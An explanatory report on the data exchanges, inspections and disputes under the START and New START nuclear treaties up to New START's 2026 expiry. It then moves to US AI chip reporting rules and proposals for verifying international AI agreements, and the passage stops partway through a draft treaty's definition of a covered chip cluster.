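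An early correction to the American data shows how an error at one base also made two national totals wrong. In an agreement reached after the treaty by its consultative commission, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the parties changed the number of training silos for Minuteman II missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base, Montana, from one to zero. This reduced the national figure for Minuteman II training launchers from four to three, and the figure for all American training launchers from 11 to 10. The human rights group Equipo Nizkor reproduces the agreement along with the treaty.

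Under the counting rules, a total could also change when no weapon had moved. In January 2009 the United States listed 50 silos built for the Peacekeeper missile as Minuteman III silos. In July it listed them as Peacekeeper silos again, which slightly raised the American warhead total because empty silos still counted. According to the post, the rules probably allowed this, but the reason for the change was unclear.

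### Listed data and agreed data

In the Vienna troop talks, NATO had spent years demanding agreement on the starting numbers. START's negotiators did not need such agreement, because the parties could still challenge most figures in the Memorandum after the signing.

The exception was Section I, where the two governments agreed on the initial figures for warheads and throw-weight per missile. Inspectors can check the number of missiles at a base, but the number of warheads each missile type counts for is set by a rule. Without a common rule, the two governments could have counted the same missiles and still reached different warhead totals.

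The Soviet Union had 224 launchers for the SS-N-18, a submarine missile. Each missile had originally counted as seven warheads, which would have made 1,568, but the two sides agreed to count three, which made 672. The choice of rule changed the count by 896 warheads, equal to almost 9 percent of the Soviet total. A party could later lower the number for certain other types if it gave 30 days' notice. Under these provisions, the United States listed its 500 Minuteman IIIs with 1,200 warheads in 2005, compared with 1,500 in 1990. For the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, neither the warhead number nor the throw-weight could change.

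If the parties disagreed about the throw-weight of a new type of missile, the owner's figure counted until the commission settled the dispute. The total was therefore always complete, but an owner with a doubtful figure had little reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

The treaty did not cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, and the two governments did not try to list them by site. In a separate declaration, the Soviet Union promised to report each year the maximum number it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, never above 880. It would also name the types of vessel that could carry them, but only in confidence. The promise was political, and the two sides were still looking for a way to verify such figures. A list by ship would have been hard to check because the missiles are small and a ship that can carry nuclear ones may be carrying conventional ones.

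### Updates and notifications

The first figures were for September 1, 1990, eleven months before the signing. The negotiators chose that date in late 1990 to leave time to exchange and study the data before signing.

Because of the early date, the Memorandum was already outdated when the presidents signed it. It lists 12 launchers for the SS-N-17 missile, all on one submarine, which the Soviet Union had already eliminated. Both sides knew this and left the entry to be deleted in the first update.

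START took effect on December 5, 1994, by which time the Soviet Union had broken up and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had taken over its obligations. Each party then had to provide:

- a complete new set of data within 30 days, with figures for the day the treaty took effect
- another complete set within 30 days of the end of every six-month period
- a notification of any change in the data within five days

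The six-monthly lists came to give figures for January 1 and July 1.

This timing avoided a problem CFE inspectors had faced in 1992, when they began work with figures 17 months old. In February 1995 the commission also postponed the baseline inspections by 40 days, so that they ran from the end of February to the end of June. When the inspections began, inspectors had lists less than three months old and notifications of later changes.

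The treaty allowed a party to suspend notifications and inspections during an "operational dispersal", when it sent its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers away from their bases. It did not limit how often or for how long a party could do this. A government that feared attack would hardly have agreed to keep reporting where its missiles were, but the exception also meant that the exchange could lawfully stop in a crisis, when the other side would most want it. Notifications, including a full update of the data, had to resume within three days of the announcement that the dispersal was over, and inspections a day later.

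The parties could publish much of the data they received. Under the rules in the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), the six-monthly data had to stay confidential for three months, so the list for July 1, 2009 came out on October 1. Outsiders could then study the numbers at each base, but neither party could publish the other's coordinates or site diagrams without its agreement.

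### Keeping the records at home

A country can report every change within five days only if it knows about the change first. The US Air Force's *Administrative Tools*, a chapter of the service's instructions for START reporting, describes how it gathered the information. Units had much shorter deadlines than the government did:

| Event | Deadline for the unit | Deadline for the national notification |
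|---|---|---|
| Change in the Memorandum's data | 24 hours afterwards | 5 days afterwards |
| Arrival of a non-deployed missile from another site | 12 hours afterwards | 48 hours afterwards |
| Bomber's visit to another listed site passes 24 hours | 1 hour after that point | 8 hours after that point |
| Planned conversion or elimination | 35 days beforehand | 30 days beforehand |

If a base received a Peacekeeper missile from a depot, someone in the unit had to recognize that the treaty required a report, find the right form and enter the missile's type, its departure and arrival sites, the dates and the means of transport. A computer checked the entry's format and consistency with the treaty. Officers at the unit's higher command reviewed the form and could approve, change or reject it. It then went to a central office at Langley Air Force Base, Virginia, which compared the missile's serial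 number with its own records, ran further checks and added coordinates where the form needed them. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the government's channel to the other parties, sent them the final version. Each office kept a log.

The Air Force tracked individual weapons by serial number in its own data base so that it could give the other side reliable totals by type and site. The central office removed these internal numbers before the message was sent. START did not require serial numbers, except that missiles for mobile launchers had unique identifiers.

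The chapter also lists a code for every Air Force site it covers. Malmstrom has three, for its missile fields, maintenance area and display of old weapons. Museums have codes too, including the Air and Space Museum in Washington and a Korean War museum in Seoul, because a bomber on display looks like one in service.

The treaty's notification forms were numbered up to 153. A party that did not understand a notification could ask for clarification with form 142, and the sender could answer or correct the notification with form 143. The parties could thus do much of the work of keeping their lists accurate without any diplomat raising a dispute.

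### The inspections

The treaty provided for nine kinds of inspection and three kinds of exhibition, at which the owner had to display weapons for the other side to examine:

| Inspection or exhibition | What it was meant to confirm |
|---|---|
| Baseline data | The first updated list is right about the site |
| Data update | Later lists and notifications are right about the site |
| New facility | The first figures for a newly declared site are right |
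| Suspect-site | Nobody is secretly assembling missiles for mobile launchers |
| Reentry vehicle | A missile has no more warheads than its type counts for |
| Post-exercise dispersal | A base has no more mobile launchers than its entry shows, including those still away |
| Conversion or elimination | The owner has converted or destroyed a weapon |
| Close-out | The owner has finished closing a site |
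| Formerly declared facility | A closed site is not back in forbidden use |
| Technical characteristics exhibition | Missiles and launchers match their listed dimensions |
| Distinguishability exhibition | Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles look different from those without |
| Baseline exhibition | Bombers listed as converted meet the rules for conversion |

Each side could make up to 15 data update inspections a year. The CFE quotas were much larger, but START covered far fewer sites. The Federation of American Scientists says that over two dozen American sites were open to START inspection. If a state had 30 sites and two had false entries, 15 visits to different sites chosen at random would have a 76 percent chance of finding at least one. Under the final CFE quota of 15 percent a year, the chance would have been only about 28 percent for a state with two false entries among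 900 objects of verification.

The U.S. State Department reported that American facilities hosted 30 START inspections of all kinds in 2002 and another 30 in 2003.

Unlike the CFE Treaty's challenge inspections, suspect-site inspections gave no right to visit undeclared places. Inspectors could make them only at plants that the Memorandum named for the purpose. Each side relied mainly on satellites to monitor undeclared places, and the treaty made this easier in a few ways. Up to seven times a year, a party could ask the other to display the weapons at a chosen base in the open. For mobile missiles on trucks, crews had to open the garage roofs and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after the request. Inspectors also watched the gates of certain missile factories continuously, as they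 had under the INF Treaty.

### Wrong names and wrong numbers

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission handled problems that routine messages did not settle. It had five members after the Soviet breakup, and to reduce delays they agreed that the United States and at least one other member could sign an agreement and send it to the rest. Silence for 30 days normally counted as consent.

By the US Department of Defense's list, the commission produced 55 agreements. Several of them corrected the Memorandum. One concerned coordinates, and remains confidential.

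Some errors were trivial. Annex I listed each side's names for the other's weapons, and it swapped the American names for two old Soviet bombers. The M-4 should have been Bison A and the 3MS-2 Bison B. The United States informed the Soviet Union, and by 1996 the commission was using the right name for the 3MS-2 in its statements.

Another correction added six SS-24 missiles to the Soviet Union's stock of undeployed missiles for mobile launchers, raising it from 60 to 66. According to a footnote, the six were the silo version. The earlier figure was off by a tenth because of how the six had been categorized.

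The Memorandum also listed 37 Soviet test launchers, although the treaty allowed only 25. The list gave holdings as of September 1990, and the limit applied only from the day the treaty took effect, so the excess was neither an error nor a violation. The accurate count showed that the Soviet Union had to destroy 12 launchers by that day.

The United States was responsible for a later omission. The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), a collection of statements to the commission up to 2002, records that Russian inspectors saw an inert mock-up of a Poseidon submarine missile at the Washington Navy Yard's museum. The mock-up had stood there since 1980, but the United States had left it off its list of museum pieces. The Americans called the omission inadvertent, and nothing suggests otherwise, since the mock-up was in a public museum.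 They promised to include it in the next update.

The parties argued longer over missiles that looked alike. The Minuteman II and Minuteman III had identical first stages, so an inspector in a depot could not tell them apart. The United States permanently labeled each stage II or III, and the parties agreed that inspectors could use the labels when counting. The labels were convenient but weak evidence, because the country under inspection had applied them. The 26 remaining first stages of the older Minuteman I had the same dimensions and were also labeled, but Russia still maintained that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. The Americans answered that the distinction made no practical difference, since the treaty did not limit the number of undeployed missiles of either type.

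### Weapons away from their listed sites

The two sides deliberately listed some weapons at places other than their actual locations. A missile submarine being overhauled in a shipyard stayed on the list of its home base. Otherwise the shipyard would have become a declared site, and neither navy wanted inspectors near the sensitive equipment there. According to the American commentary, this was acceptable because satellites can generally keep track of submarines. American submarines operating from Holy Loch in Scotland were listed under Charleston, South Carolina. The United States maintained that Holy Loch was not a base as the treaty defined the term, and promised to leave it within five months after the treaty took effect.

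The July 2009 list, the last under START, still counted the launchers on at least two Russian submarines that were in overhaul and on others that Russia was dismantling. *Last START data exchange* estimated that about 2,528 of the 2,683 listed warheads were on usable weapons, and said even that was probably too high.

A similar case arose on land. In 2000 Russia listed nine SS-25 launchers at one part of the Drovyanaya base and nine at one part of Yoshkar-Ola, but it lacked the money to finish the garages there and kept the launchers in the two bases' maintenance areas. The United States agreed to tolerate this temporarily. If it asked to inspect the missiles or see them on display, Russia also had to open the unfinished garages at the listed location, so that it could not keep a second set of launchers there. The Americans planned to review the arrangement after about two years and warned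 that they would end it if Russia did the same elsewhere.

### Boundary changes

Russia's redrawn diagrams had caused the worst dispute of the CFE baseline in 1992. START's parties set rules for such changes in February 1995, before the first baseline inspections. A party that wanted to redraw a site's boundary to exclude a building first had to remove weapons and equipment covered by the treaty from the excluded area and tell the other parties what would happen to each building. The commission then had to agree on the new boundary and on how inspectors would check the excluded area. A party could change a boundary without the commission's agreement only if the change excluded nothing.

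The parties recorded these decisions in a numbered series of joint statements. The US State Department's *Joint Statement Number S-1* (1996) moved the boundary of the maintenance area at Teykovo. Such changes could take years. In March 2000 the United States accepted a diagram of the Nenoksa missile test range that Russia had dated December 5, 1994. Russia had turned part of the range into a space launch site and agreed to let American inspectors into that part once, during their next visit.

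### The covers over the warheads

The hardest problems arose in inspections of reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. Inspectors had to confirm that a missile carried no more of them than the number the treaty assigned to it. The host could keep them covered to protect their design, but a loose or bulky cover could also hide how many there were.

Russian inspectors raised such concerns about the Minuteman III, which counted as carrying three warheads. The Americans considered their covers lawful but made several concessions, which they described to the commission in June 1997. They let inspectors look at the lower part of the missile's front section through viewing ports, and lifted parts of a safety screen. At one team's request, escorts loosened the cords so that the soft covers hung over the reentry vehicles and showed their approximate size and shape.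 For the Peacekeeper, the United States gave the other parties a photograph of the arrangement inspectors had seen that April and promised to present the missile the same way in future.

The Russian SS-25 missile counted as carrying one warhead, and its cover had a rigid frame. The US Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes a solution the parties reached almost 12 years after such inspections were first allowed. In February 2006, Russia held a three-day demonstration for the Americans at its Vypolzovo base. The two sides measured the cover and signed a report. The cover was 229 centimeters long, its outer rings were 134 and 132 centimeters across, and the narrowest opening in its rear ring was 87 centimeters.

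Later inspections were to establish that the cover on a missile was the same kind of cover, fitted in the same way:

1. The escorts threaded a wire through all the parts of the rear frame, so that nobody could take it apart, and the inspectors sealed the ends.
2. The inspectors measured the same four dimensions. They repeated the measurements during the visit and took the averages.
3. The escorts tied a cord to the rear frame, long enough to hang out from under the cover. The inspectors sealed the cord too.
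4. The escorts fitted the cover, and the inspectors had 15 minutes to examine the front of the missile, with the sealed cord in view.
5. The escorts removed the cover, and the inspectors checked that the wire, cord and seals were intact.

If every average was within 5 percent of the 2006 figure, the report would record that the inspectors had "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads. The confirmation was indirect because they would have checked that the cover matched the one from the demonstration and inferred the number from that. Five percent of the length is about 11 centimeters, so the match did not have to be very close, but the procedure made it much harder to use a larger cover or alter the frame. It also kept the warhead's design secret, which was the cover's purpose.

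### Unsettled questions in 2009

START expired on December 5, 2009. The parties do not seem to have published a list of the questions still unresolved, so the best guide is what they had failed to settle in earlier years. In its compliance report of August 2005, the U.S. State Department wrote that some complaints about American conduct had been under discussion since 1995. Most concerned procedures for inspections, test flights of submarine missiles and the measurements that missiles broadcast during tests. A few were more substantive, such as how the United States equipped and positioned its heavy bombers, and whether certain launchers were the type it claimed. The United States maintained that it was complying in every case, but acknowledged making and correcting some errors.

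Russia and the United States also disagreed about how to eliminate the Peacekeeper. The United States held that the treaty's rules for destroying mobile missiles applied only to the Peacekeeper's first stage. In December 2000 Russia repeated that the rules applied to the whole missile and that inspectors had to verify its destruction. Some of the other complaints in the 2005 report were probably also unresolved in 2009, but none of the complaints the report describes was about a missile missing from the American lists.

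## New START's data exchange and its end, 2010–2026

START expired in December 2009 with nothing to replace it, and for more than a year Washington and Moscow received no full list of each other's missiles and bombers. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010, and it took effect on February 5, 2011. It set three limits, which both sides had to meet within seven years:

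- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

A missile counted as deployed while it was in an operational launcher. If a crew took it out for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed.

New START's exchange kept START's timetable of full lists every six months and notifications of changes within five days, except that the parties updated warhead numbers only in the six-monthly lists.

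### Counting the warheads on each missile

Under New START, each country reported the number of warheads it had actually mounted, rather than a fixed number for each type of missile as under START. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), the last START list showed over 5,900 American warheads when the Pentagon put the deployed number below 2,200.

New START still counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither country normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so a count of the weapons actually on board would have been zero.

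Under START, American analysts could count silos in satellite photographs and multiply by the fixed number of warheads assigned to each missile type. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and a Russian crew could add two without changing anything a satellite could see. The treaty therefore introduced a new check, the Type One inspection, at bases for missiles, submarines or bombers. The host first stated how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host had to let them count its warheads. If the host claimed that an object on the front of the missile was not a warhead, it could use a neutron detector to show this. Type Two inspections covered non-deployed weapons at places such as storage depots, as well as sites that a party had closed.

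Each side could conduct ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year. START had allowed 28, but one Type One inspection covered as much as two START inspections, and American inspectors had 35 sites to cover, down from around 70. The Union of Concerned Scientists concluded that the United States could verify the new treaty with as much confidence as the old one.

That seems right for the bases, but more doubtful for the missile factory at Votkinsk. The George W. Bush administration had agreed to end American monitoring at the factory gates, and Russia refused to restore it. Instead, Russia had to announce each missile at least 48 hours before it left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it. An inspector at the gate could have caught an unannounced missile, but a satellite might have missed it by not being overhead at the time.

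### One missile's records

START had required unique identifiers only on missiles for mobile launchers, as the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* sets out. New START required one on every missile and heavy bomber. The owner chose the format and applied the number, but could not change it after reporting it. The United States planned to use its bombers' tail numbers as identifiers.

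A missile's number went on its first stage. Nobody can read a number inside a sealed canister or a silo, so the owner also had to put a copy on the canister and, for a deployed missile, on or near the launcher.

This example shows how the records would have tracked an invented Russian missile, number 7301, which travels in a canister on a truck. It uses the forms published by the U.S. Department of Defense.

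| Event | Deadline | Record of missile 7301 |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the Votkinsk factory | At least 48 hours before | Form 9: type, identifier, factory and date of exit |
| It reaches a missile base | Within 5 days after | Form 3: 7301 appears as non-deployed, and the base's stock rises by one |
| A crew loads it on a launcher | Within 5 days after | Form 3: 7301 becomes deployed |
| A six-month period ends | Within 30 days after | Form 2: the new full list includes 7301 at its base and its warheads in the base's total |
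| Inspectors visit the base | During the visit | The host states how many warheads 7301 carries, and inspectors can read its number and choose it for a count |
| The army fires it in a test | Within 5 days after | Form 3: 7301 leaves the list |

Each notification had a unique number made up of the year, its place in that year's sequence and the form used. It also had to cite any earlier notification it followed from. An analyst in Washington could start with the number an inspector had read on a canister and trace the missile back to the day it left Votkinsk.

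According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), a non-deployed missile found outside its listed location would have put its owner in violation of the treaty. If inspectors had found a missile whose identifying number was not in any notification, Russia would have had to explain where it came from.

The identifiers were less useful for detecting missiles kept away from listed sites. Each country numbered its own missiles, and when a missile was sealed in a canister, inspectors could read only the copy of its number on the canister. Russia could have painted 7301 on a second, secret missile, and inspectors would have discovered the duplicate only by seeing both missiles or by finding one where 7301 was not supposed to be.

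### The inspection record

In the treaty's first year, each side made all 18 of its allowed inspections, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They had made 328 inspections in total by the time inspections stopped in March 2020. The combined maximum of 36 a year would come to 324 over nine years, so the two countries had used practically every inspection they were allowed.

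Notifications continued without the inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) reports 21,727 by the spring of 2021. The last available total, as of February 1, 2023, is 25,449, an average of nearly six a day over 12 years. The final number is somewhat higher, because Russia kept sending notifications until the end of February and the United States until the end of May.

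These totals show how much the two sides did, but not how accurate their lists were. The treaty's confidentiality rules barred either government from releasing inspection results without the other's consent.

### What the parties could publish

Under START, anyone could study the list of Russian bases three months after the exchange. New START was more restrictive. Each country could publish whatever it liked about its own forces, but only the three totals that counted against the treaty's limits for the other's. Releasing anything else required agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The *Analysis* singles out coordinates, site diagrams and unique identifiers as data that neither side could release without such agreement.

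These were the published totals for March 2021:

| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,357 | 1,456 |
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 651 | 517 |
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 800 | 800 | 767 |

Outsiders could learn more from the American totals than from the Russian ones because the United States also released a breakdown of its forces. The Federation of American Scientists took the numbers of bombers and land-based missiles from the previous breakdown, subtracted their 448 warheads from the total, and estimated that 909 warheads were on 200 submarine missiles. It could not do the same for Russia from the published totals.

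Both governments had an obvious reason to keep their detailed lists secret, since other nuclear powers could have read published lists without providing their own. But the secrecy left the public with no earlier detailed Russian list to consult when the exchange stopped.

### The dispute over converted launchers

Russia's main complaint was about weapons the United States had removed from its count. To get down to 800, the United States had disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 tubes in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. It had also stopped counting four training silos. Russia accepted none of these changes. Adding the 101 items back would have put the American total at 901.

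According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia maintained that it could not confirm that the converted launchers could not be returned to nuclear use, and wrote to the US Congress about it. The United States replied that it had followed the agreed procedures and that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible.

The procedures support this, at least as the American *Analysis* describes them. A converted tube had to be incapable of launching a missile. The owner could devise its own method but had to demonstrate it the first time and make each converted submarine or bomber available for inspection for 30 days. The *Analysis* acknowledges that START had counted the training silos but argues that they did not meet New START's definition of a launcher because nobody intended to launch a missile from them.

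Russia's concern also had some substance, because the United States could restore the submarine tubes it had taken out of use as the treaty required. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening them after March 1, 2026, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the job will take several months, if not years.

Both sides knew which weapons were at issue but disagreed about whether they still counted, so better data would not have settled this. The commission discussed the dispute for years without resolving it.

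### The breakdown, 2020–2023

The two countries halted inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they kept exchanging lists and notifications. In February 2021, Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years, two days before it would have expired.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June, but Russia sent none. When the United States tried to conduct its own inspection in August, Russia refused. According to The Washington Times (2023), Russia described the refusal as retaliation for an American ban on flights from Russia. In November, Russia also called off meetings of the consultative commission.

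On February 21, 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia gave formal notice on February 28 and stopped sending notifications the same day, but promised to stay within the three limits. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid, so in its view Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it.

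The United States responded in two steps, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). On March 30, after confirming that Russia would not provide its six-monthly list, the United States withheld its own. On June 1 it stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989.

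In May 2023, the United States still published its three totals for March: 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers overall. It listed the Russian totals as "Not provided".

NATO governments had kept giving Russia their CFE data for nearly four years after it stopped reciprocating. Under New START, the United States withheld its list as soon as Russia failed to provide one. It hoped the pressure would bring Russia back, and said it would reverse the measures if Russia complied. Russia did not resume sharing data in either case.

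### What Washington could certify without data

When the Senate approved New START, it required the president to report every January on whether Russia was complying. These reports show how American confidence changed as sources of information disappeared.

During the pandemic, the United States had Russian lists and notifications but no inspections. The Federation of American Scientists judged in 2021 that the lists and notifications, together with satellites, had been adequate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes, however, that the State Department could not confirm for 2022, 2023 or 2024 that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the year. In 2022, Russia was still providing data and had refused only inspections and meetings.

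Russia's last list, for September 2022, included 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and 540 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700.

In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* covering 2024, the State Department wrote that the United States had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But it found that Russia had probably been near the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have gone slightly over it. The department called this a serious compliance concern, though it did not find that Russia had broken the limit and saw no threat to American national security.

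A small excess could have come from routine maintenance. The American total fell by 100 warheads between September 2020 and March 2021, which the Federation of American Scientists attributes to launchers moving in and out of maintenance. A Russian submarine with 16 missiles and four warheads on each would add 64 warheads to the Russian total when it returned from an overhaul. An increase of that size would put a country with 1,549 warheads over the limit until it took others out of service.

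With the treaty fully working, the United States would have had several ways to follow this:

- Russia would have given its total every six months, along with the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base.
- Notifications would have shown within five days that the submarine's missiles were deployed again.
- At a base, Russia would have had to state the number of warheads on every missile there, and inspectors could have checked one of them.

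The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* acknowledges that restoring all this would not have removed every doubt about the number in 2024. Inspections alone would have been a fairly weak test for a small excess. If Russia had 450 deployed missiles and ten secretly carried extra warheads, ten random inspections in a year would have had only about a 20 percent chance of finding one.

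The bigger loss was probably the lists and notifications, which had given inspectors and analysts specific figures to check. After February 2023, the United States had only Russia's general promise to observe the limits. Russia repeated that promise in December 2024 but refused to provide any information to support it. American intelligence could still rule out a large violation but could not determine whether a small one had occurred.

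Outsiders cannot check the American finding either. The Federation of American Scientists reports that it rested on national technical means, and the State Department put further details in a classified annex.

### Expiry and its aftermath

New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include verification. Donald Trump said in October that it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." He wanted a better agreement that included China. The United States gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

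Russian officials then said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. American officials denied reports of an informal agreement. China has repeatedly refused to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and Russia wants any treaty that includes China to include Britain and France too.

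On September 28, 2026, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on replacing New START should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers since February. That is fairly reassuring about launchers, but anyone outside the two governments would have difficulty detecting extra warheads on existing missiles.

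As of December 2026, no treaty has replaced New START, and neither country is obliged to give the other a list of its long-range nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that inspectors will return soon. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed that states monitor each other's launchers and bombers with government or commercial satellites. This could replace some of the information the lists provided, but satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile.

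## Reporting rules and treaty proposals for AI chips, 2023–2026

No treaty requires a state to list its AI accelerators. The closest measures so far are a few US rules and bills, most of them abandoned or unfinished, under which companies would report to the US government on their chips or large clusters (groups of accelerators networked to work together).

### What governments have asked for

| Measure | Who reports | What they report | Status in December 2026 |
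|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Anyone who acquires, builds or owns a very large cluster | That it exists, where it is and its total computing power | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | American companies with such clusters, or training very large models | A notice every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Never became final |
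| Data Center Validated End User program, October 2024 | Operators outside the United States that apply to join | Inventory, every six months | Probably still in force |
| Chip Security Act, introduced May 2025 | Depends on the method the Commerce Department chooses | Evidence of where exported chips are | Under negotiation in Congress |

The executive order set a very high threshold. It applied to a cluster in a single data center with fast network connections and a peak speed of $10^{20}$ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so reaching the threshold would have taken

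$$\frac{10^{20}}{9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 101{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would have been enough. The order did not specify which number format to use. Probably nobody had a cluster of either size in 2023, and the Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to fall under its later proposal.

The order also did not require reports to include the number or model of the chips. On Fetter's scale of detail, it required a list by site but not by type. An inspector visiting one of these data centers would have had a figure for its computing power, but no declared number of chips to compare with a count.

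The Validated End User program is much closer to an inventory. Exporters normally need a license to sell advanced accelerators to many countries. Under the program, the US government vets a data center operator once, and exporters can then ship to it without separate licenses. In return, the operator keeps logs of the chips it receives, reports every six months and accepts visits by American officials. This routine is much like START's, except that a company takes the place of a state. But only operators that want the authorization take part, and data centers in China are not eligible, so the reports could never add up to a national total for any country.

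In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration split the program into two versions as part of a broader export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. There is no public sign that the department has abolished the program itself, but the program doesn't seem to matter much in practice. When the department approved large chip sales to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, it used separate authorizations.

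China licenses companies that sell data center services, and developers file new projects with planning authorities, but no published rule appears to require a list of accelerators by model, number and site. The government may still have these figures, since it could ask operators for them without publishing a rule.

### The chip location bill

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defense bill. The draft allows several ways to verify a chip's location: someone inspects the facility, the company attests to the location, or the chip responds to a signal that reveals roughly where it is.

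The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. This is Foster's recollection of a private conversation; the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions. Still, Foster took part in the discussions, and the association has a commercial reason to be pessimistic about the requirements.

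The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose another method and never require an inventory. She also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips out, or bring them back, beforehand. The INF Treaty's short-notice visits were meant to prevent this.

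Even with surprise visits, the bill would cover only exported chips. It would give the U.S. government partial information about accelerators abroad and give other governments none about those in the United States. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Negotiators expect to release the final text of the defense bill in December 2026.

### From nuclear inspections to AI treaties

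Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) was an early study of what nuclear arms control implies for AI. Baker examined how three types of nuclear agreement had been verified and compared them with possible rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states had already managed. That preparation would be substantial, because engineers would have to develop ways to check what chips were doing without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to set up an incomplete system early so that they could close its gaps quickly if needed.

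Later proposals draw on his study. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite it as precedent for letting foreigners monitor sensitive sites continuously. Baker and colleagues use it to answer the worry that a list of data centers would also serve as a target list. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

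In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that one could also draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the nuclear record, that states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. They don't fully endorse this conclusion, but it is worth taking seriously, because the treaties that required the most detailed lists came after decades in which both sides had built most of the weapons they wanted.

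### Four proposals compared

Only one of the four main proposals is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban large training runs (the computations that create an AI model) and much AI research. The other three proposals study how states could verify a range of possible agreements, so they specify less.

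| Proposal | What a state declares | Threshold | Who receives it | How others check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Data centers that hold AI chips, and the number of chips in each | No fixed number | A central registry | Inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips, possibly with cameras between visits |
| Baker and colleagues | Who owns large clusters, and what they use them for | The computing power of "thousands" of high-end chips | A government or a third party | Inspectors trace random chips from factory to destruction, alongside technical monitoring and interviews |
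| Harack and colleagues | Computing hardware and the work it does | No fixed number, but small data centers count | Other states, directly or through an institution | Monitoring equipment in data centers, cross-checked with intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections | More than 16 H100-equivalents | A new technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China | Inspections, satellites, whistleblowers and a limited number of challenge inspections |

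### Sixteen chips or thousands

The biggest difference is the threshold. The draft treaty applies to any "covered chip cluster", and its definition has three parts:

- **Computing power.** The chips together exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty measures this with the 16-bit speed of an H100, so 16 of them come to 15,824 trillion operations per second.
- **Memory.** Chips also count if their combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes.
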